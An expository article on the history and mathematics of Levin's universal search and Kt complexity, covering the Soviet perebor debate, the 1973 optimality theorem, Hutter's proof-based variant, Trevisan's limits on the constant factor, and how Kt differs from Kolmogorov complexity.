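# Levin's universal search and Kt complexity: origins and formal properties

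## The search problem and Levin's 1973 paper

Universal search, or Levin search, is an algorithm for problems whose solutions are quick to check. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter programs more of the time, and tests their outputs. Leonid Levin, then in Moscow and later at Boston University, announced the result behind it in a two-page note in 1973: every such problem has an algorithm that is at most a constant factor slower than any other, apart from a small amount of added time. Kt complexity, a related measure of strings, adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time. Both combine ideas from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, and algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the programs that produce it.

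### Search problems

In a search problem, the task is to find, for a given string x, a string y such that a relation A(x, y) holds. An algorithm called the verifier must be able to check the relation in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. The length of y must also be bounded by a polynomial in the length of x.

Factoring is an example. Given x = 8051, the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is x. The verifier only has to multiply 83 by 97 to accept that pair, but finding the pair by trying every possible divisor takes a number of steps exponential in the number of digits. Satisfiability is similar. Given a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, the task is to find values that make it true. Checking one assignment is easy, but there are 2^n of them, or about a million billion for 50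 variables.

In his lecture notes, *Fundamentals of Computing*, Levin splits a search problem into a decision part (does a suitable y exist?) and a constructive part (produce one). Universal search is about the constructive part. The decision versions make up the class NP, and P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are equal. According to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), problems like sudoku might only seem hard, and one trick might solve them all.

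### Programs and Kolmogorov complexity

A universal machine is a fixed machine U that can run any program p, given as a string of bits. Alan Turing showed that such machines exist. If the programs form a prefix-free set, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, U can detect where each one ends without an end marker. The set {0, 10, 110} is prefix-free, but {0, 01} is not, because 0 is the beginning of 01.

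For any prefix-free set of programs, the sum of 2^(-|p|) over all programs p in the set is at most 1, where |p| is the number of bits in p. This is because 2^(-|p|) is the probability that an endless sequence of fair coin tosses begins with p, and no sequence can begin with two different programs from the set. (For the three-string example, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8.) One can therefore give each program a share 2^(-|p|) of some resource, such as computing time, without running out.

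The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x, however long the program runs. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most million-bit strings have complexity close to a million.

The choice of U changes K by at most an additive constant. For any other machine V, there is a program v that makes U imitate V. Putting v in front of a program for V gives a program for U with the same output, so K measured on U exceeds K measured on V by at most |v| bits for every x. Shen (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Kolmogorov Complexity*, compares this construction to a self-extracting archive. The constant can be large, and the definition doesn't single out a best machine. Bauwens and colleagues (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, examined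 stricter requirements of universality and found that in many cases they leave the set of admissible complexity functions unchanged.

No algorithm computes K. Suppose one did. Then for any number m, a program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first x with K(x) > m. Such an x exists because only finitely many programs have m bits or fewer. But the program that finds it consists of a fixed text plus the number m, and writing m down takes about 2 log m bits even in prefix-free form. So K(x) would be at most 2 log m plus a constant, which for large m is less than m and contradicts K(x) > m. Shen notes that this argument resembles the paradox of "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words", a phrase of twelve words that defines the number.

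### The dispute over perebor

By the 1950s, Soviet mathematicians were arguing about whether exhaustive search, which they called *perebor*, could be avoided. Most of what follows comes from Trakhtenbrot's *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* (1984) and from Levin's recollections. Trakhtenbrot and Levin were on the same side of the argument, and Trakhtenbrot calls his survey a personal account.

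The problem under study at the time was circuit design. Claude Shannon had shown by a counting argument that nearly all Boolean functions of n variables need switching circuits with about 2^n/n switches or more. His argument does not identify a specific function of this kind, and the obvious way to find one is to search through all functions and all circuits. Sergei Yablonsky conjectured in 1953–54 that no method could avoid this exhaustive search, and in 1959 he announced a proof.

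Yablonsky's theorem concerned classes of Boolean functions closed under adding or deleting dummy variables, permuting variables, and fixing some variables to constants. Such a class either contains every Boolean function, or its hardest members fall short of the maximum complexity by a constant factor. So if a sequence of functions has near-maximal complexity, its closure under these operations contains all Boolean functions. Yablonsky concluded that any algorithm producing the sequence must in effect have examined them all.

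Trakhtenbrot objected that the theorem does not address speed. Perebor is supposed to be slow, yet he could describe a Turing machine that prints a sequence with the same closure property at one bit per step. Kolmogorov also objected. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, the text of a talk at the STOC 2021 conference, Levin (2022) says Kolmogorov thought the claim baseless because Yablonsky had considered only a specific type of algorithm. Kolmogorov's own example was multiplication. Everyone believed that multiplying two numbers takes a number of steps quadratic in their length, and he challenged his seminar to prove it, but Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster method.

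Trakhtenbrot's group in Novosibirsk tried to restate the question in terms of running time. In 1966 Trakhtenbrot proposed a model in which a machine must compute f(x) with the help of an oracle that only answers questions of the form "is f(x) equal to y?". The brute-force machine asks about each string y in turn. Trakhtenbrot conjectured that for many functions no machine could do essentially better, and his student Michael Dekhtiar proved it in 1969. In today's terms, Dekhtiar showed that P and NP differ relative to some oracle, which Baker, Gill and Solovay published independently in 1975. This result does not settle the question for ordinary computation, where an algorithm can exploit how the verifier works instead of just querying it.

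One of Trakhtenbrot's own doubts about the model is directly relevant to Levin's theorem. He saw no reason why an exhaustive search should try strings in the same order, such as alphabetical order, for every x. It seemed more natural to him to let the order depend on x.

### Levin's route to the theorem

Levin came to the problem from Kolmogorov complexity, which he and Zvonkin had surveyed in *The Complexity of Finite Objects* in 1970. In the STOC talk, he recalls his excitement at Kolmogorov's use of a universal algorithm to define complexity optimally. He noticed that a similar construction gives an optimal algorithm for Tiling, the problem of filling a square with edge-matching tiles, given the first row. Every search problem reduces to Tiling, so every search problem also has an optimal algorithm.

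Levin's web page *Hardness of Search Problems* records that Kolmogorov found the optimality result too abstract and too straightforward to publish. Kolmogorov was much more interested in the remark that everything reduces to Tiling. Levin thought the reductions worth publishing only if he could extend them to some popular problem, and he spent years trying unsuccessfully to do so for graph isomorphism and the search for small circuits.

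The deadlock ended when Levin got into trouble with the authorities and friends advised him to publish what he had while he still could. He submitted several papers in 1972. Kolmogorov agreed to support publishing the optimal algorithm on condition that Levin include the universality results. "I guess I must thank the communists for this publication", Levin said in 2021.

These recollections date from decades later, but Trakhtenbrot's earlier survey matches them on the main points. He reports that Levin lectured on the results in Moscow and Leningrad in 1971 and in Novosibirsk in April 1972, and was denied his doctorate on political grounds. He adds that Levin was also motivated by an interest in computing Kolmogorov complexity under a time limit.

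### The contents of the note

*Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin 1973) reached the journal on 7 June 1972 and appeared on pages 115–116 of its ninth volume. The published English translation is poor, so the discussion below follows Trakhtenbrot's reprint, which corrects the translation and, among other changes, deletes the word "sequential".

Levin begins by calling two functions f and g comparable when a polynomial in each one bounds the other. More exactly, there must be a fixed exponent k such that f(n) never exceeds (g(n) + 2)^k, and the same must hold with f and g exchanged. A search problem asks, for a given x, for some y of length comparable with that of x such that A(x, y) holds, where an algorithm tests A in time comparable with the length of x. He then lists six problems:

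1. Given a finite set and a covering of it by 500-element subsets, find a subcovering of a prescribed size.
2. Given a partial table of a Boolean function, find a formula of a prescribed size, in a standard form (an OR of ANDs), that agrees with the table.
3. Determine whether a propositional formula is provable or refutable, which is essentially satisfiability.
4. Given two graphs, find a homomorphism of one onto the other, a mapping that preserves edges.
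5. Given two graphs, find a copy of one inside the other.
6. Given the border of a matrix of integers from 1 to 100, and rules about which integers may be neighbours, fill in the rest. This is a form of Tiling.

In Theorem 1, Levin states that if some search problem cannot be solved in time less than f(n) on inputs of length comparable with n, then neither can any of these six. His reason is that the six problems are "universal", meaning that every search problem reduces to each of them. His reduction from a problem A to a problem B consists of three fast algorithms: r turns an instance x of A into an instance r(x) of B, s turns solutions for x into solutions for r(x), and p turns solutions for r(x) back into solutions for x. Lipton (2011), in *Levin's Great Discoveries*, singles out p as the distinctive part because it converts a solution of B into an actual solution of A, rather than only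 showing that one exists.

Computer scientists now call universality in this sense NP-completeness. Stephen Cook had published the same discovery for satisfiability in 1971, and Richard Karp extended it to many combinatorial problems in 1972. Quanta Magazine notes that neither knew of Levin's work until years later. According to Trakhtenbrot, Cook's and Karp's papers reached the Soviet Union in 1973 at the earliest.

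### Theorem 2

The optimality result takes up one sentence near the end. For any search problem, Levin states, there is an algorithm that solves it in a time "optimal up to multiplication by a constant and the addition of a number comparable" with the length of x. Call the algorithm S, and let B be any other algorithm that solves the same problem. Writing T for running time, the theorem asserts that

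T_S(x) ≤ c · T_B(x) + q(|x|)

for every x that has a solution, where c is a constant and q a polynomial.

The constant c may depend on the problem and on the competitor B, but not on x. If B takes n^2 steps on inputs of length n, S takes at most a constant multiple of n^2 steps, plus the added term. Levin puts no limit on how large c may be.

The added polynomial allows for work that S cannot skip, mainly running the verifier on a candidate answer before accepting it. Suppose that B prints correct answers in n steps but the verifier takes n^3. S must still run the verifier, because it has no guarantee that B is correct. If B takes exponential time, the polynomial hardly matters. Gurevich, in *On Kolmogorov Machines and Related Issues*, restates the theorem without the added term, but for algorithms that invert a function "conclusively". This appears to mean that B must also confirm its answer,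 so B's time already includes the checking.

Levin claims the theorem for Kolmogorov–Uspensky machines, which Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspensky published in 1958. The memory of such a machine is a graph instead of a tape. Each node has a bounded number of links, and each step changes only a small neighbourhood of the active part. Levin gives no reason for the restriction in the note, but it is probably there because constant factors, unlike polynomial bounds, are sensitive to the choice of machine. His lecture notes give the simple example of testing whether a string consists of the same word written twice. A one-tape Turing machine takes quadratic time because it moves back and forth, while a machine with pointers takes linear time. Grigor'ev (1976), in *Kolmogoroff algorithms are stronger than turing machines*, later constructed a task that separates the models in real-time computation.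 An algorithm that must simulate every competing algorithm with constant overhead per step has to switch between their computations quickly, which is easier with a graph than with a tape.

Trakhtenbrot points out that the guarantee covers only inputs for which a solution exists. If there is none, the theorem gives no bound on how long S takes to find that out. He mentions as open Juris Hartmanis's question of whether some algorithm is optimal in both cases.

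### Why the theorem went unnoticed

The note does not prove Theorem 2 or describe the algorithm. Trakhtenbrot thought this was one reason why the theorem "did not attract the attention it deserved". The other was that readers were too impressed by the complete problems. Even in Novosibirsk, where Levin had lectured, nobody knew his algorithm, so Vladimir Sazonov published his own in 1980. Gurevich, who helped to popularise the theorem, also says that it was virtually unknown and that the note is hard to read.

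In *On Optimal Inverters*, Chen and Flum apply Levin's result to proof systems and Gödel's incompleteness theorems, among other things, and remark that a simple diagonalization yields it. In *The Levin Translation*, Fortnow (2024) used the AI model Claude to produce a cleaner English text, then asked it to fill in the missing proofs. Claude labelled these proofs "educated guesses", and they are not evidence of how Levin reasoned in 1972.

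For that, Trakhtenbrot relied on a later paper by Levin. Its method still goes through all candidate strings, but starts with those that a short, fast program can produce from x. Sazonov's algorithm used a similar ordering. Trakhtenbrot took some satisfaction in this outcome because it made perebor, in the right order, an optimal method.

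## How universal search works and why it is near-optimal

To solve a search problem for an input x, universal search proceeds in phases k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase k it runs every program p of at most k bits from a prefix-free set, starting from scratch on x, for at most 2^(k-|p|) steps. If p outputs some y in time, the verifier checks whether A(x, y) holds, and the steps of the check count toward p's limit. The search ends when a y passes. If none passes, phase k + 1 starts with each program's step limit doubled.

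In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps, a 9-bit program gets 2, and a 10-bit program gets 1. Every program starts afresh in each phase, but this at most doubles the total number of steps, because each program's step limit doubles from one phase to the next. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes the same search as running all programs in parallel, each with a fraction 2^(-|p|) of the time. The phases imitate this on a machine that runs one program at a time.

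### The bound

Let p be any program that solves the instance x in t steps, including the verifier's check. Phase k costs at most

Σ 2^(k-|r|) = 2^k · Σ 2^(-|r|) ≤ 2^k

steps, where the sums run over the programs r of at most k bits. The inequality holds because the weights 2^(-|r|) of a prefix-free set sum to at most 1.

Program p succeeds once its allowance 2^(k-|p|) reaches t. This happens in phase m = |p| + ⌈log t⌉ at the latest, where ⌈log t⌉ is log t rounded up to a whole number. All phases up to m together take at most 2 + 4 + ... + 2^m steps, which is less than 2^(m+1). Rounding log t up less than doubles t, so 2^m is less than 2 · 2^|p| · t, and the whole search takes fewer than

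4 · 2^|p| · t

steps. If another program finds a solution earlier, the search ends earlier. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, credits this proof to Ray Solomonoff and has a 2 in place of the 4, because he assumes that p uses up its last allowance exactly.

The constant in Levin's 1973 theorem is 4 · 2^|p|, excluding simulation overhead. The added polynomial term is the verifier's running time multiplied by the same constant.

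### A worked example

Suppose a 20-bit program solves x in 10^6 steps. The base-2 logarithm of 10^6 is just under 20, so the program succeeds in phase 40, where its allowance is 1,048,576 steps. By then the search has taken fewer than 2^41 steps, or about 2.2 · 10^12.

Now suppose that a 30-bit program solves the same instance in 100 steps. It succeeds in phase 37, where it is allowed 128 steps, and the search ends within 2^38 steps, or about 2.7 · 10^11. The shorter program is allowed 131,072 steps in that phase, which is too few for it to finish. The ten extra bits reduce the longer program's allowance by a factor of 1,024, but it is 10,000 times faster, so the search finds it first. In effect, the search goes through programs in order of |p| + log t, the quantity that Kt minimizes.

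A 200-bit program is as long as 25 characters of text, and most useful programs are much longer. Even at this length, the factor 2^200 is about 1.6 · 10^60. A computer performing 10^18 steps per second would need about 10^42 seconds for that many steps, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

On small instances, universal search finds a solution before a long, clever program can help. For every solution y, a program only slightly longer than y ignores the input x and prints y. For a formula with 50 variables, universal search therefore stops after about 2^50 steps, multiplied by some overhead for the printing program and the check, so it is never much worse than trying every candidate. A clever 200-bit program starts to help only when formulas have roughly 200 variables or more, and at that size neither universal search nor exhaustive search is feasible.

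### What "optimal" means here

The factor 4 · 2^|p| depends on the program p and not on the instance x, as the 1973 theorem requires. The bound holds even if nobody knows which program is best or whether a good one exists. A program that succeeds on x may print wrong answers on every other input, because the verifier rejects them. The bound also holds for all programs at once, so the running time on each x is below the smallest value of 4 · 2^|p| · t that any program achieves on x. The program that achieves this minimum may differ between instances.

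Some problems have no algorithm that is optimal even in this loose sense. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some computable yes-or-no question, every algorithm can be replaced by a vastly faster one. In the version in Levin's lecture notes, for any algorithm that takes t(x) steps, there is another that takes on the order of log t(x). Search problems with a solution avoid this because one can run an unknown program and quickly check its output.

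### The cost of simulation

The proof counts only the steps of the programs themselves. An actual search also has to interpret each instruction, count the steps, and clear the memory before starting the next program. If this adds a fixed amount of work per step of p, only the constant grows. If the extra work per step grows with the amount of memory p uses, the proof no longer gives a constant factor.

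A Turing machine may need many steps to simulate a single step of another algorithm. Gurevich (1999), in *The Sequential ASM Thesis*, describes the machine's head "creeping painfully slowly back and forth" to do this. Theorists usually accept the slowdown because it is only polynomial, but Gurevich wants step-for-step simulation. Levin's lecture notes give an estimate for an extreme case, in which a Turing machine simulates a parallel machine whose memory is a graph of s nodes. Each simulated step can take on the order of (s log s)^2 steps, because the Turing machine keeps the graph as a list on its tape and has to re-sort it.

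Kolmogorov–Uspensky machines avoid most of this by following links directly. Each node has a bounded number of links, which Gurevich justifies on the physical ground that only so many bits fit next to one another in space. Arnold Schönhage's pointer machine also bounds the number of pointers leaving each node, but any number may lead to it. When Gurevich discussed the two models in 1988, nobody knew whether Kolmogorov–Uspensky machines could simulate Schönhage's step for step. Levin stated his 1973 theorem for Kolmogorov–Uspensky machines but used Schönhage's type in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities* (1984). In both cases, "optimal" means optimal among algorithms for the same kind of machine.

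Hutter defines the running time of every program p as the number of steps that the universal machine U takes to run it, so t already includes the time spent on interpretation. He still has to assume that U can interrupt one program and switch to another without losing time.

### Limits, and what follows if P = NP

Universal search needs a fast verifier because it checks the output of every program that halts within its allotted time. It runs forever on an unsatisfiable formula, where the guarantee does not apply. Giving half the time to an ordinary exhaustive search makes it stop, but only after that search has tried all 2^n assignments.

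Suppose P = NP. Then some program decides in polynomial time whether a formula is satisfiable. It can be extended to find a satisfying assignment by setting the first variable to true, checking whether the formula is still satisfiable, changing the value to false if it is not, and repeating this for each remaining variable. This takes about n decisions for n variables, so the extended program p also runs in polynomial time. Universal search is at most 4 · 2^|p| times slower than p. Since the length |p| is fixed, this factor is constant, and universal search also finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time.

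Chedid presents universal search as a method for these problems once someone proves P = NP, but its running time does not depend on the proof. If P = NP, the search already runs in polynomial time, even though no one has proved it. Even then, universal search would not recognise unsatisfiable formulas, because the time after which it could safely give up depends on the length and speed of the unknown program p.

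P versus NP is still open. In the March 2025 revision of his lecture notes, Levin writes that nobody knows whether all search problems have polynomial-time algorithms.

### The objection that the constant is too large

An algorithm that may be 10^60 times slower than its competitor is useless in practice, even if that factor is constant. Trevisan (2010) points out in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* that the search may be extremely slow even when a program of about ten bytes solves the problem quickly. Ten bytes is 80 bits, which already gives a slowdown factor above 10^24.

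A cruder search, which Hutter takes from a textbook by Li and Vitányi, shows how weak a guarantee "up to a constant factor" can be. It numbers all programs and gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every fourth step, program 3 every eighth step, and so on. Program n therefore runs about 2^n times slower than it would alone. There are about a million 20-bit strings, so a 20-bit program could have a number near a million and run slower by a factor of about 2^1,000,000. But the phased search is itself a program on the list, with some fixed number s, so the crude search is at most about 2^s times slower than the phased one on every instance. Since 2^s is a constant, the theorem's optimality guarantee holds for both searches.

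Oded Goldreich, a complexity theorist who commented on Trevisan's paper, considers the overhead secondary. He argues that people complain about it only after they understand the proof, and that most would have thought the theorem false before then. This is a fair defence of the theorem's mathematical interest, but not of the algorithm's speed.

Levin disputes that the constants have to be enormous. In his STOC talk, he argues that brains evolved for life in the trees, yet people prove Fermat's Theorem, so they must have some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing built in. In his view, the difficulty is that every wasted bit in a program doubles the search time, so the universal machine would need an exceptionally economical programming language. Levin suspects that brains have one, because people largely agree on what is neat and what is cumbersome, but he adds that "this is just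 a feeling".

The argument is suggestive at best. It doesn't identify a universal machine on which good programs for hard problems are short. Mathematicians also build on centuries of other people's work, as Levin acknowledges, whereas universal search starts from nothing on each instance. Solomonoff proposed shortening programs by reusing earlier solutions, an idea that belongs to the theory of inductive inference.

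Levin also turns the dispute into a precise question. Take an NP-complete search problem, such as colouring the nodes of a graph with three colours so that neighbours differ. Is there an algorithm S for it that no other algorithm can beat by a factor of ten, even on an infinite subset of the inputs? In symbols, S would have to satisfy

T_S(x) ≤ 10 · T_B(x)

for every competitor B and all but finitely many of the inputs x that B solves. The exceptions are necessary because B can always store the answers to a finite number of instances in its own text. The number ten is arbitrary, and any other reasonable constant would do.

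Universal search does not settle the question, because Levin asks for one small constant that covers all competing programs. The proof gives a separate constant for each program, and these constants grow without limit as the programs get longer. Levin notes that the definition of time has to rule out fake speed-ups, such as using a larger alphabet so that each step does more work, or leaving out the final check. He presented the question as open in 2021.

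### Trevisan's question about program length

Trevisan asked whether the slowdown could depend polynomially on program length instead of exponentially, a question he first heard from Charles Rackoff. For satisfiability, this would need an algorithm S such that whenever some program A finds a satisfying assignment for a formula of length n in t steps, S also finds one in at most t times a polynomial in n and the length of A. Trevisan proved that such an S exists if and only if P = NP.

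If P = NP, an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm will do. For the converse, take any satisfiable formula φ and write a program A_φ that contains both φ and a satisfying assignment for it. A_φ prints the stored assignment when given φ and searches exhaustively on any other input. Its length and its running time on φ are both proportional to the length of φ, so S must solve φ in polynomial time. Every satisfiable formula has such a program, so S solves all of them in polynomial time, and P = NP follows. The argument doesn't require anyone to find A_φ, because the guarantee covers every program that exists.

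Unless P = NP, no better way of sharing time among programs can make the constant factor polynomial in program length, because some short programs just print an answer. By similar reasoning, reducing the slowdown only to about 2^(|p|/2) would still let the search find assignments for n variables in about 2^(n/2) steps, far fewer than the 2^n of exhaustive search. Trevisan's theorem is compatible with Levin's hopes, however, because it does not rule out small constants for particular useful programs.

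Trevisan found the same exponential overhead in two other Levin results. One is a function that is one-way (easy to compute but hard to invert) if any one-way function exists. If every one-way function takes at least 200 bits to program, Levin's construction guarantees no security for inputs shorter than about 2^200 bits. Trevisan showed that removing this overhead would require proof techniques that fail when all algorithms get access to an oracle.

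### Hutter's algorithm for problems without a fast verifier

Many problems have no quick way to check an answer. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. As far as he knew, checking a proposed product took as much work as computing it. He replaces the check of each answer with a proof about the program.

Hutter's algorithm starts from a known program p*, which may be very slow, or from a formal specification of the function to compute. A faster program p qualifies only if a formal proof shows that, for every input x, p gives the same output as p* and finishes within t_p(x) steps, where t_p is a computable time bound. The algorithm runs three processes in parallel.

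- With 10% of the time, process A goes through all possible proofs in order of length. Whenever a proof establishes the two facts for some p and t_p, A adds the pair to a list.
- With another 10%, process B computes the bounds t_p(x) for the pairs on the list. It shares its time as universal search does, with weights 2^(-|p|-|t_p|), and records the program with the smallest bound so far.
- With the remaining 80%, process C runs the recorded program for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time restarting with whichever program is currently best. When one halts, C prints the result.

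Hutter proves that for every qualifying p the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time(t_p(x)) + c_p,

where time(t_p(x)) is the time needed to compute the bound itself. The 5 comes from process C. Once B has recorded p, C finishes in the first run longer than t_p(x), which has at most 2 · t_p(x) steps. All of C's runs together have at most 4 · t_p(x) steps, and dividing by 80% gives 5. Hutter could lower the factor to just above 4, and a later overview, *The New AI*, credits him with 1 + ε for any positive ε.

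The exponentially large constants are now in the other two terms. The constant d_p is 40 · 2^(|p|+|t_p|), but it multiplies only the time needed to compute the bound, which is often negligible. Volker Strassen's method, for example, multiplies n × n matrices in about n^2.81 steps, and computing that bound takes only about (log n)^2 steps. Given only the schoolbook method, which takes about 2n^3 steps, Hutter's algorithm would match Strassen's up to a factor of 5 on large enough matrices. If a program has no quickly computable bound, one can use its actual running time as t_p, but then d_p multiplies the program's running time again.

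The constant c_p covers the time needed to find the proof. It is about 40 · 2^(L+1) · L^2 for a proof of L bits, up to a further constant factor. For a 1,000-bit proof, which would be very short, this is more than 10^300 steps. Unlike the overhead in universal search, it does not grow with the running time of p, so it becomes negligible for sufficiently large inputs. Process A does not depend on x either, so an algorithm that solves many instances can keep its list and do this search only once.

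Chedid proposes a simpler variant and claims to eliminate the large additive term, but his analysis assumes that the search stops within t_p(x) steps. His algorithm does not reach a proof of L bits until its time limit is at least 2^L, so the term remains. Trevisan's argument also applies here. Each program A_φ has a polynomial-length proof that whatever it prints satisfies the formula. If the additive term were polynomial in the lengths of program and proof, P would equal NP.

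The proof requirement excludes fast programs that are correct but have no proof of it. Without this exclusion, Hutter's theorem would contradict Blum's. The proofs also let the algorithm handle decision problems, including satisfiability for unsatisfiable formulas, on which universal search never stops. This partly answers Hartmanis's question about an algorithm that is optimal whether or not a solution exists, though Hutter's algorithm is optimal only among programs with the required proofs. It has no such proof itself because, as Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter, proving it correct within the same formal system would also prove the system consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof.

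## Kt complexity, its contrast with Kolmogorov complexity, and the cost of computing it

If a program p solves an instance in t steps, universal search needs fewer than 4 · 2^|p| · t steps. Ignoring the factor of 4, the base-2 logarithm of this bound is |p| + log t. Kt(x) is the smallest value of this sum over all programs p that output x in t steps. The conditional version, Kt(y|x), is the same minimum over programs that output y when given x as input. For example, if a 100-bit program prints a million zeros in 4 million steps, the Kt of that string is at most 122, because the logarithm of 4 million is just under 22.

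### Levin's definition and the listing theorem

According to Allender's *Ker-I Ko and the Study of Resource-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, Levin developed Kt in the early 1970s but did not publish a formal definition until 1984, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities*. That paper mostly ignores running time, but one short section considers it for the task of finding a shortest program for a string, given the string and the program's length.

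Levin uses natural logarithms and minimises |p| + ln t, where the length |p| of an n-bit program is n · ln 2, or about 0.69n, rounded down. The machine reads the bits of p one at a time and produces no output if it tries to read past the end. The programs that it reads exactly to the end therefore form a prefix-free set. As with K, there is an optimal machine, on which Kt exceeds its value on any other machine by at most an additive constant.

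This constant depends on fast simulation. The pointer machines in Levin's paper can simulate every program with only a constant-factor slowdown, which adds a constant to log t. A universal Turing machine may need about t log t steps to simulate t steps, which adds log log t. In *Power from Random Strings* (2005), Allender, Buhrman and colleagues use Turing machines and accept an extra term logarithmic in the length of the string.

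Levin proved that an algorithm can list all strings x with Kt(x|y) = n in time e^n, or 2^n if Kt is measured in bits. This follows from the phases of universal search, in which a program p that runs for t steps finishes within phase k exactly when |p| + log t ≤ k. Without the verifier, phase k on input y therefore produces exactly the strings x with Kt(x|y) ≤ k, in at most 2^k steps.

Levin adds that Kt is minimal among measures with this property, but only "within a constant factor". Suppose an algorithm can also list the strings of value n in 2^n steps for some other measure. Then n and a string's position on the list are enough to describe the string. The position takes up to n bits, because the algorithm can print at most 2^n strings in that time, and the running time adds up to n more through the log t term. Kt can therefore be about twice as large as the other measure. Levin notes that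 a variant, the smallest Kt of any set that contains x, removes the factor, because the whole list is such a set and describing it doesn't require a position.

Universal search tries candidates y in order of Kt(y|x), whereas ordinary exhaustive search tries them in order of length or alphabetically. Levin pads the solutions with zeros until the verifier's running time is linear in their length. Any program then needs about as long to print a padded solution as the verifier needs to check it, so checking increases the total time by at most a constant factor.

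P versus NP can be stated in terms of Kt. Allender credits Levin and Leonard Adleman with observing that P = NP if and only if every satisfiable formula φ of length n has a satisfying assignment v with Kt(v|φ) = O(log n). If P = NP, a fixed program finds an assignment in n^c steps, which adds c log n to Kt. Conversely, if such assignments always exist, an algorithm can list all strings with Kt(v|φ) up to c log n in about n^c steps and check each of them.

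Adleman described a very similar measure, which he called "potential", in a 1979 MIT technical report, where he acknowledged communication with Levin. Levin wrote in his 1984 paper that Adleman had expressed related ideas. Adleman's report never became a journal article and, by Allender's account, did not circulate widely. In their textbook, Li and Vitányi present Kt together with the optimal search it makes possible, and trace time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity to Levin, Adleman and a 1977 paper by Robert Daley on inductive inference. Allender considers this history incomplete. Kolmogorov's original 1965 paper already contained a time-bounded version, and Allender thinks that complexity theorists took up the subject largely because of conference papers from 1980 onwards.

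### What changes when time counts

K(x) is never larger than Kt(x), because log t is never negative. The two are close whenever some nearly shortest program for x is reasonably fast. Doubling the running time t adds one bit to log t. A running time of n^3 contributes 3 log n bits, or about 60 bits for a string of a million bits. A running time of 2^n contributes n bits, as many as it takes to store an n-bit string outright.

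Unlike K, Kt is computable. We can compute Kt(x) by running universal search on an empty input until some program prints x. The number of the phase in which this happens is Kt(x), rounded up. For an n-bit string x, this takes at most 2^n · poly(n) steps, because a program that contains x and prints it limits Kt(x) to n plus a small multiple of log n. The same procedure does not give K(x), because a shorter program that is still running may print x later.

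Some strings have very low K and nearly the highest possible Kt. Fewer than n bits allow at most 2^(n-1) prefix-free programs, since each has weight at least 2^(-(n-1)) and the weights sum to at most 1. At least half of all n-bit strings therefore have Kt of at least n. Let z be the first of them in alphabetical order. A program can find z by computing Kt for one string after another, and it consists of a fixed text plus the number n, so K(z) is at most 2 log n plus a constant. But |p| + log t must be at least n for every program p that prints z in t steps, so

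t ≥ 2^(n-|p|).

If the fixed text has 200 bits and n is 1,000, the program has about 220 bits and must run for at least 2^780 steps.

The proof that K is uncomputable uses the same construction, but Oliveira notes in *Randomness and Intractability in Kolmogorov Complexity* that the argument fails when the complexity measure includes running time. For Kt, the construction instead shows that any deterministic algorithm that receives n and prints an n-bit string with Kt of at least n must run for almost 2^n steps. Tossing n coins produces such a string at least half the time.

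Kt also lacks symmetry of information, a basic property of K. For n-bit strings x and y, K(x, y) equals K(x) + K(y|x) up to an error of order log n, and the same holds with x and y exchanged. So, up to this error, x contains as much information about y as y does about x. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, credit Detlef Ronneburger with proving in 2004 that the property fails for Kt.

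Factoring shows why running time matters. If x is a pair of primes and y is their product, a short program computes either from the other, so K(x|y) and K(y|x) are both small. Kt(y|x) is also small because multiplication is fast. But if y has 2,000 bits and each prime has 1,000, finding x from y by trial division takes up to about 2^1000 steps, which adds about 1,000 to the sum of program length and log running time that Kt minimizes. Storing one of the primes in the program adds about as much. Faster factoring methods add less, and Kt(x|y) is the smallest sum over all programs that compute x from y.

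Two other time-bounded measures have similar names. For a fixed time bound t, K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(|x|) steps, and its value can change enormously with the choice of universal machine. KT, which Allender and colleagues work with, uses |p| + t instead of |p| + log t, where the program p computes single bits of x on request. KT(x) is polynomially related to the size of the smallest circuit whose truth table is x.

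### Why completeness does not settle MKtP

MKtP is the problem of deciding whether Kt(x) is at most k, given a string x and a number k. Running universal search up to phase k answers it in about 2^k steps, which is exponential when k is close to the length of x. The problem does not seem to belong to NP, because a program that demonstrates Kt(x) ≤ k may run for almost 2^k steps, so a verifier cannot quickly confirm that it prints x.

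MKtP belongs to EXP, the class of problems solvable in time 2^q(n) for some polynomial q. By the time hierarchy theorem, algorithms can solve more problems when given more time, so EXP is larger than P. If every problem in EXP reduced to MKtP by an ordinary polynomial-time reduction, MKtP could therefore not be in P. Allender and colleagues studied the closely related R_Kt, the set of strings whose Kt is at least half their length. A fast algorithm for MKtP would also recognise the strings in R_Kt.

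One common type of polynomial-time reduction, which makes all its queries to R_Kt at once, cannot reduce every problem in EXP to R_Kt. Suppose it could, and take a problem in EXP whose inputs are strings of n zeros. The i-th query depends only on n and i, and the reduction produces it in polynomial time, so the query's Kt is O(log n). A query longer than some multiple of log n therefore has too low a Kt to be in R_Kt, and exhaustive search can answer the shorter ones in polynomial time. The reduction would thus solve the problem in polynomial time without access to R_Kt, but EXP contains problems of this kind that are not in P.

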